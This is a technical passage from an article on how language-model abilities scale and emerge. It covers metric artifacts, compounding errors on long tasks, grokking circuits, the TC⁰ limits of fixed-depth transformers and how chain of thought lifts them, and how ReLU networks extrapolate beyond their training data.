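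Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, each after two worked examples. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

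Four models are too few to rule out an abrupt change between them, especially as the largest is 26 times the size of the next. But the pattern holds more widely. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appear under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which depends on the probability assigned to each option, the jumps disappeared.

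Other evidence suggests a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, for models at different stages of training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only when the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level. These curves plot performance against loss instead of model size, so they don't directly contradict the LaMDA result. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

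### When every step has to be right

Even if a smoother metric removes the jump, the sharp metric may be the one that matters. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, resemble the hurdle because one wrong step can make every later step wrong.

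Suppose a model has to complete a task of 50 steps and can't correct mistakes. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing the task is *p*⁵⁰, which is 0.5% when *p* is 0.90, 60% when it is 0.99 and 95% when it is 0.999. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would look negligible.

We can also ask how long a task the model completes half the time. Setting *p*^*H* = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

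H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

For the same three values of *p*, this is about 7, 69 and 693 steps. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage. Steady reductions in the error rate can therefore make this length grow rapidly, even when accuracy on single steps barely seems to improve.

If researchers know the steps, they can measure each one in smaller models and anticipate the jump. Barak's main objection is that they often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. They may then be unable to tell which new tasks a model with ten times the training computation will solve, even if they can forecast its loss precisely. On this argument, some jumps can be unpredictable even if nothing changes abruptly inside the model.

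### How errors accumulate on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures this on a task whose steps are known. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it reads one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt contains all the knowledge the model needs and the complete plan, so the model only has to execute the plan.

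In one experiment, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing intermediate steps. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Larger models then stayed correct for many more turns, although they had no advantage in knowledge or planning. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

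The simple formula is too optimistic because the accuracy of a single turn falls as the task continues. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which points to a problem with long inputs. This problem was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suspect that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors.

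Models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also managed far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432.

The formula can be too pessimistic for other tasks because it counts any error as a failure. A model writing computer code, for example, may notice a mistake and undo it. Sinha and colleagues also stress that real tasks involve many more possible actions, so success at keeping running totals is necessary for long tasks but not sufficient.

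### A smooth curve made of many small jumps

The explanations so far derive a jump in the score from gradual improvement. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a smooth loss curve from jumps. It assumes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. It also assumes that a network learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and that the *k*th quantum is useful on a share of the data proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1).

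A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever a prediction requires one of the others. Adding up the shares of the unlearned quanta gives an avoidable loss proportional to 1/*n*^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/*N*^α. Rarer quanta need more data, because each one must appear in the training data a minimum number of times before the network learns it. The avoidable loss therefore falls more slowly with data than with parameters, with an exponent of α/(α+1) instead of α.

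This relation between the two exponents can be tested. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for parameters is 0.34, so the relation predicts 0.25 for data, while the fitted value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar discrepancy for training time, where the model usually predicts too small an exponent. It proposes alternatives in which an adaptive optimizer lets the network learn rare skills sooner.

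Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on a dataset made to satisfy its assumptions. It combined 500 sparse parity puzzles, each depending on a different set of three switches out of 100. Extra inputs indicated which puzzle to solve, and some puzzles were much more common than others. As the width or the amount of data increased, networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it within a narrow range. They learned the common puzzles first, and the average loss over all 500 approximately followed the predicted power law.

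The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single skill. For most, it dropped at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on several skills, but it also fits a process with no separate skills.

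They then looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same internal parts to predict them. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should fall off as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about −1.08 according to these models' loss curve. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The Chinchilla exponent would imply −1.34, which is also within that uncertainty, so this is a weak test.

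Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

### Predicting when each skill appears

Theory can predict each jump in a simple enough setting. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a mixture of parity puzzles with a model that has two parameters per skill. Their product measures how well the model has learned the skill. The gradient of each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so learning is very slow while both are small. It speeds up as they grow and levels off when the skill is complete. Each skill's learning curve is therefore S-shaped, and it rises sooner for skills that occur more often in the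 data.

They compared this with a neural network trained on five puzzles, each with three relevant switches out of 32. They set the model's one adjustable constant using a separate network trained on a single puzzle, then used the model to predict when the five-puzzle network would learn the others. The fifth puzzle was 13 times rarer than the first, and the network took about 13 times as many steps to begin learning it.

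The same approach worked for data. The network needed about 800 examples of a puzzle to learn it, which amounts to roughly 1,350 examples in total before it learns the most common puzzle and 17,700 before it learns the rarest. For size, it needed about four hidden units per puzzle, although results varied more between runs. In a separate test, the time a transformer took to learn each puzzle also followed the predicted power of the puzzle's rank.

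These jumps are sharp but predictable, because the experimenters know how often each skill occurs and how hard it is. The model also assumes that learning one skill neither helps nor hinders learning another. Neither condition is likely to hold for language, where skills often build on one another and nobody has a list of them.

### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) doesn't need such a list. It assumes that understanding any piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set. For example, to work out who "they" refers to in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader must know how pronouns work and know something about councils and protests. The paper also assumes that a model's avoidable loss closely tracks its mistakes on multiple-choice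 questions about such texts.

By the Chinchilla formula, ten times more parameters and data cut the avoidable loss roughly in half. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a larger model on 5%. If we join the texts in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in about 10% of the pairs. Each joined text requires twice as many skills, which we can pair at random. The calculation that guaranteed the smaller model a certain competence at single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

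Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. But the theory assumes the scaling law and doesn't explain how training produces this ability. It also covers only test texts from the same distribution as the training texts, apart from the added questions.

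*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills. It picks several skills at random and asks a model to write a text that uses all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. From the number of possible combinations, Yu and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 was probably producing some combinations it had not seen in training. This supports the general idea, but it doesn't test whether ten times the scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

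Arora and Goyal predict gradual improvement and write that most abilities do emerge slowly. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a threshold from a similar framework. It treats skills as points in a network, with random links between skills that the model can combine. While skills have fewer than one link on average, only small groups are connected. Above one link, a single large group forms, and at 1.5 links it contains about 58% of all skills. Performance on a task that requires connected skills would then improve suddenly. If a task mixes skills with different thresholds, its score averages over them and rises more smoothly.

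### Grokking and the circuit behind it

Researchers have to look at a network's weights to find out whether something changes abruptly inside it. They have done this most thoroughly for grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first described in *Grokking* (2022), in small networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 exceeds 113 by 37. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than guessing on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen sums can rise to 100%. The fewer sums it trains on, the longer this takes.

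Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves modular addition. It represents each number *a* as an angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

then gives the position of the sum, along with a similar identity for the sine. The network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. With a single value of *w*, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so the network adds up the scores for several values. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the computation and measuring the effect.

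Once they knew the circuit, they could define **progress measures**, quantities that track how far it has developed during training. At first the network memorizes the training sums. It then gradually builds the circuit, but still answers unseen sums poorly because the memorized part interferes. Finally, training removes the memorized part, and accuracy on unseen sums rises quickly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) emphasizes that the parts responsible for the jump are present before the test loss drops. As with sparse parity, the weights change gradually before the network suddenly succeeds.

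The delay depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training data and still fail on new examples. It gets those right only when its weights are within a certain range. The researchers used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like tasks.

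The circuit can vary too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found different circuits for the same addition task in networks with different designs or training settings. For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer converts the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents 2 and 4. Earlier work missed this pattern because it analyzed the weights with mathematics suited to addition.

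### Do language models go through phase transitions?

Wei and colleagues call the jump in a score a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that no one would have expected from the behaviour of smaller systems. In the teacher-student models of statistical mechanics, the term has the stricter meaning of a change that happens at a calculable threshold and becomes sharper as the system grows. A plot of scores for a few model sizes can't show that a language model undergoes this stricter kind of transition.

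Some internal changes do appear abrupt. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction heads formed in a distinct transition during training, in models of various sizes. But this transition happens over time within one training run, so it doesn't follow that a model just above some size contains a mechanism that a slightly smaller one lacks.

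Luck can also produce an apparent threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes transformers trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their random starting weights and order of examples fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did poorly. If the share of successful runs rises from 20% at one size to 60% at the next, the average improves steadily. But a researcher who trains only one network per size may see a sudden jump, a smooth curve or no change, depending on which cluster each run falls into.

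In such a case, successful and unsuccessful runs really do differ, but the ability does not appear at one particular size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp drops they saw for individual tokens might be noise of this kind, and that finding out would require several runs at each size.

A jump might also come from an improvement in a more general ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, working together. On this view, a model that gets better at using worked examples could improve on many tests at once without learning a new skill for each.

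### Predicting abilities from loss

If scores depend mainly on loss, a scaling law should help predict them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* defines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition applies even when models reach the same loss with different combinations of size and data. However, researchers can locate the loss threshold only after some model has crossed it. Arora and Goyal also note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in ability.

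Forecasting a score from smaller models requires a measure that improves before the score does. The loss on the correct answers improves earlier, but for the six tasks Wei and colleagues examined, it wasn't enough to predict where the score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues more specifically estimate the success rate per token, extrapolate it to a larger model, and raise it to the power of the answer's length in tokens.

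Small errors in such a forecast grow quickly with the length of the task. If researchers predict a success rate of 99% per step and the true rate is 98%, they will expect the model to complete 60% of 50-step tasks, but it will complete only 36%. For 500 steps, the forecast is about 0.7% and the true rate about 0.004%. Self-conditioning would add to the error, since accuracy on isolated steps doesn't measure how the model behaves after a mistake.

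Another approach, suggested by Michaud and colleagues, is to estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text. A rare skill should appear later than a common one. This works for mixtures of parity puzzles, where the experimenters set the frequencies. For a language model, someone would first have to identify the skill and then count the passages that require it.

Some thresholds may have a simpler cause: the smaller networks have too few layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps might require a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps. A network with too few layers would then fail however much data it had, unless it could write out intermediate steps.

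## What a network of fixed depth can compute, and what written reasoning adds

A transformer with 32 layers passes every token through all 32, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but hardly any sequential work. At each position, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network transforms the result. Attention uses only what the previous layer produced, so if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits the number of steps.

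A layer consists of several smaller operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break these down until each combines at most two numbers. By this count, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters needs at most 4,490 sequential operations per token, and the model with 27 billion needs at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times higher. Doubling the input length adds at most 20 operations in the larger model.

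### The circuit class TC⁰

Theorists describe this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple yes-or-no function. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. **TC⁰** is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit of constant depth count how many of its inputs are 1.

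*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof that transformers lie in this class. For each part of a layer, one builds a small circuit that does the same calculation, then connects these circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is too. The circuit needs majority gates for attention, because attention averages over all positions.

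The proof assumes that the number of digits in each calculation grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For a fixed number of digits, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit, the class AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. Unlike TC⁰ circuits, AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an even or odd number of ones. TC⁰ circuits can also multiply long numbers or add up a long list of them.

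### Following five objects through a series of swaps

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5. We swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, CBEDA and finally CDEBA, so A ends up in position 5. If we do the second swap before the first, A ends up in position 3. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to work out where a ball ends up. The obvious method is to apply the swaps one at a time, which takes as many sequential steps as there are swaps.

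Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking the pieces in a chess game can be equally hard if the record gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Their other examples are tracking the variables in a computer program and tracking who holds which coin in a story.

The belief that this task lies outside TC⁰ rests on a theorem and a conjecture. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a series of rearrangements of five objects. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ circuits could track five objects through any number of swaps, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹. The conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which would mean they can't.

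Most complexity theorists accept the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) lies outside TC⁰. With four objects or fewer, the task breaks down into stages that require only counting, so constant depth is enough.

In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a simple recurrent network learned the five-object task with a single layer. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input. The newer state-space models S4 and Mamba also appear to update a state, but Merrill and colleagues proved that they too lie in TC⁰, and these models failed to learn the task with a fixed number of layers.

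### How far extra layers go

Following the swaps takes far fewer layers than the number Wei and colleagues suggested for sequential tasks, which grows in proportion to the number of steps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at once, so 1,024 swaps become 512 rearrangements, then 256, and, after ten rounds, a single one. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so combining two rearrangements takes only a lookup in a table of 14,400 entries.

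Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can carry out this procedure for *n* swaps with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 are enough for 262,144. The same holds for every **regular language**, a yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input.

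They also show how a transformer can decide whether two towns in a road network are connected. It first finds all pairs of towns joined by a route of at most one road, then at most two, four, eight and so on. This takes 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers for *n* towns, so 32 layers can handle 128 towns. The method also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 towns. With 80 layers it could in principle handle 2.1 billion towns, but it would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

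Extra width helps much less. If the depth is fixed and the width grows only as a power of the input's length, the transformer stays in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, a fixed-depth transformer could follow a sequence of swaps of any length only if its width grew faster than any power of that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest series that the best run at each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted formula for networks of width 512 gives about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers and 313 with 24. With 6 layers, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raised the length only from about 9 to 30. Each doubling of the width added about 7 rearrangements, so reaching 313 with 6 layers would take a width of several hundred trillion if the fit held that far.

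*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers, trained on the same task, could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements respectively. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 for 8 layers. Both groups trained their networks to give the running result at every position, so the difference must come from other details of the networks, training or measurement. The number of rearrangements a network can follow therefore depends on the solution it learns as well as on its depth.

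A transformer can gain depth without gaining parameters by reusing its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also describe a transformer that repeats the same eight layers, with the number of repetitions growing as log₂ *n*, where *n* is the input length. It can recognize any regular language on inputs of any length.

### How written steps remove the limit

When a transformer writes a token, the result of a full pass through its layers becomes an input to the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. In the swap task, the model can write the order of the balls after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and one swap, so the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the number of swaps.

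Li and colleagues prove that about *T* written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with *T* gates, however deep, because the model can compute one gate per step. In their experiments with five objects, transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five answers. Transformers with written steps solved the task, but networks trained to predict the intermediate results without writing them out did not. Intermediate steps can also make training easier, but these networks had the same information during training and still needed the extra computation when they answered.

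The number of steps determines what the model can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out much of the relationship in this table, where the number of steps need only be proportional to the amount shown:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
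| log₂ *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| *n* | 1,000 | Every regular language, including swaps of five objects |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way roads |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 chains. The positive results in the last three rows assume a simplified form of attention and a small change to how the network normalizes its internal values.

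Extra tokens help only if they contain intermediate results. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers trained to write out every running result solved series of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Filler gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no additional depth.

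### Reasoning with summaries

A long chain of thought makes it harder for the model to find the right information in what it has written. Many earlier proofs assumed that the model calculates more precisely as the text gets longer, but real models round most numbers to 16 bits or fewer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) keeps the precision low and lets the network's size grow slowly instead.

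In this construction, the network writes one token for each step of a computer program. To find the current content of a memory cell, it searches for the last token that changed the cell by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions. The network's depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of program steps. The numerical precision it needs grows so slowly that a common 16-bit format is enough for texts of about 10³⁸ tokens.

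If the model regularly writes a summary of its memory and discards everything before it, the search covers only the text since the last summary. The network's size then grows with the logarithm of the memory used instead of with the logarithm of the running time. For a program that takes a million steps but uses 1,000 memory cells, the logarithm falls from about 20 to 10.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Six layers were enough with summaries, but without them, a six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on solutions well below that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while longer training helped only partly and using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic made almost no difference. The results agree with the theory, but they come from one task, and the networks learned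 from complete examples of the search.

A larger model that summarizes its work as it goes was trained only on Sudoku solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each. This is possible because hard Sudoku puzzles need more steps but no more memory. Each segment of text between summaries can stay as short as in training, even when the whole solution is a thousand times longer.

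### Do larger models solve harder problems because they can compute more?

This explanation is plausible for gains from depth, but it can't account for gains from data, because more training examples don't change which functions a network can represent. It also doesn't explain the gains from width in the light-bulb puzzle, where even the narrowest networks could represent the rule but training failed to find it.

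Greater depth doesn't ensure that training finds a solution either. One of He and colleagues' tasks combines rearrangements of four objects with counting in fives. A circuit of constant depth can solve this task for a series of any length, but transformers that didn't write out steps got only 25% right on series of 128 elements. A model would get the same score by working out the part of the answer that depends only on counts and guessing the rest.

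In another test, the four-layer transformers were trained to write only every second running result, or fewer, and did no better than chance. Four-layer networks trained on every running result can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so combining two is very unlikely to be beyond them. More probably, training didn't find the solution.

The TC⁰ limit is also of little use for predicting how a transformer will perform on inputs of practical length. It implies that the transformer will fail on some sufficiently long series of swaps, but not at what length, and most stories involve far fewer than 262,144 swaps. When a large model fails on a short input, the limit is often not the cause. Even the largest models in Sinha and colleagues' tests struggled to add short lists of numbers without written reasoning, although addition of any length is within TC⁰.

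He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and their results have the same weakness as evidence for the limit. The models had to work out an object's orientation after a series of rotations, a version of the five-object task expressed in words. Without written steps, they got at most 3% right, even with only four rotations. But they did just as badly on a version that required only addition modulo 60, which a network of fixed depth can do.

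Depth can therefore explain why a larger model manages somewhat longer sequential tasks in a single pass, provided that training finds the solution. The gains from a longer chain of thought come instead from computation at answer time, which developers can increase without changing the model's parameters. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, He and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer after only part of its reasoning. It got 13% right with the first quarter of the text, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The parameters were the same each time, but accuracy also closely followed how often the retained text already contained the answer.

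He and colleagues also compared four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With filler in place of their reasoning, the models got between 13% and 33% right, and the largest did best. Writing out their own reasoning added 52 to 60 percentage points, with no clear trend across sizes. On this test, greater size mainly raised the share of problems a model could solve without written steps. The measured share may be too low for all four models, because they had been trained to reason at length before answering.

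However, a larger model can gain more than a small one from the same allowance of written steps, even if each step is simple enough for the small one. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, larger models stayed correct over more steps, and in the Sudoku experiments a deeper model could use a longer chain.

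## What extrapolation means, and what a network does outside its data

Even when a network is deep enough for a task and training finds a solution, that solution may fail on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers disagree about whether networks extrapolate partly because they define "unlike" differently.

In the geometric definition, every input is a point in space. The **convex hull** of the training points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For numbers on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and for three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as its corners. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) calls predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation.

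*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead defines extrapolation using the **support** of the training distribution, meaning all the inputs the distribution can produce. On this definition, a network extrapolates if it answers correctly on inputs that could not have appeared in training.

Other researchers define extrapolation by a particular way in which the test goes beyond the training data. The test problems may be longer, such as sums with more digits, or harder, such as puzzles that take more steps. They may also combine familiar parts in new ways.

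A new input can require extrapolation by the hull definition but not by the support definition. In the light-bulb puzzle, each setting of the 50 switches is a corner of a 50-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the others. Every new setting therefore requires extrapolation by the hull definition, even if it differs from a training example only in one irrelevant switch. But if the training settings are chosen at random, any corner can appear among them, so no new setting requires extrapolation by the support definition. If switches 1 and 2 always match in training, as in the earlier example, the settings in which they differ are outside the support.

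Defining extrapolation by the support of the data distribution is hard to apply to language models, because almost any sentence could occur in real text. Defining it by a specific property, such as length, is more practical.

### Why nearly every image lies outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a *d*-dimensional ball. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion training points.

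A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. Most of the volume is also near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, less than 1% of the volume lies within 95% of the radius from the center.

Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues measured three standard image collections. When they used only a few pixels, many test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they added pixels and was negligible long before they reached the whole image. They found a similar pattern in the internal features of a trained network. With 10 of its 512 features, chosen at random, about 90% of ImageNet test photographs lay inside the hull, but with 30 features only 1% did.

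Networks classify images outside the hull of their training data well, so being outside the hull can't be what makes them fail. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and ask for definitions of extrapolation that better match performance. Their title is accurate under the hull definition, but their result isn't evidence that networks can solve longer or harder problems than those in training.

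### Why critics reject the hull test

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called the test useless when there are more dimensions than training examples. A hundred points span at most 99 dimensions, so a new point in a larger space almost never lies in their hull, however similar it is to them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull but says the extrapolation is limited. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be very far from the hull.

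*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) objects that the hull is misleading when data lie on a curved surface. Suppose the training points are the two ends of an arc, and the test points lie between them along the arc. The hull is the straight line joining the two ends, so every test point is outside it.

To look for such hidden surfaces, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer, then trained another network to compress the 128 values into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve almost all of the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

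But compression can itself create this impression. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to reduce all the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but the resulting pictures suggested that many lay between others.

Bonnasse-Gahot also examined errors using 16 numbers instead of eight, which left only about half of the test images inside the hull. Accuracy depended mainly on an image's distance to the nearest training image, and whether it was inside the hull made little further difference. The pattern was less consistent for the weakest classifiers. In these experiments, the better networks represented new images as closer to the training images, rather than reaching further from their data.

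### How a ReLU network continues a curve

A ReLU network with a single numerical input shows what happens far from the data. Each hidden unit replaces negative totals with zero, so its response is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. The network adds these responses, so its output is a chain of straight segments. Beyond the last kink, the output continues in a straight line.

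*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a network trained on the squares of numbers between −3 and 3. At *x* = 3 the slope of *x*² is 6, so the network leaves the interval roughly along the line 6*x* − 9. It gives about 27 instead of 36 at *x* = 6, and about 171 instead of 900 at *x* = 30. The error is *x*² − (6*x* − 9) = (*x* − 3)², the square of the distance from the interval.

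More examples inside the interval don't help. Take an idealized network whose kinks lie exactly on the curve, at equal distances from one another:

| Distance between kinks | Largest error inside the interval | Output at *x* = 6 | Output at *x* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 26.7 | 168.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 26.97 | 170.73 |
| True value | – | 36 | 900 |

As the kinks get closer together, the error inside the interval shrinks towards zero, but the outputs outside it approach 27 and 171. Rocha and colleagues found that increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 in trained networks with 12 hidden units reduced the error inside the interval by a factor of about eight. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mainly improved their placement. They argue that adding layers or units doesn't fix the error outside the interval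 either, because there are no data there to determine where the network's output should bend.

Networks with other kinds of unit fail differently. A network of sigmoid units, whose responses level off in both directions, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in transformers, are nearly flat on one side and rise in a nearly straight line on the other. A GELU network gave about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

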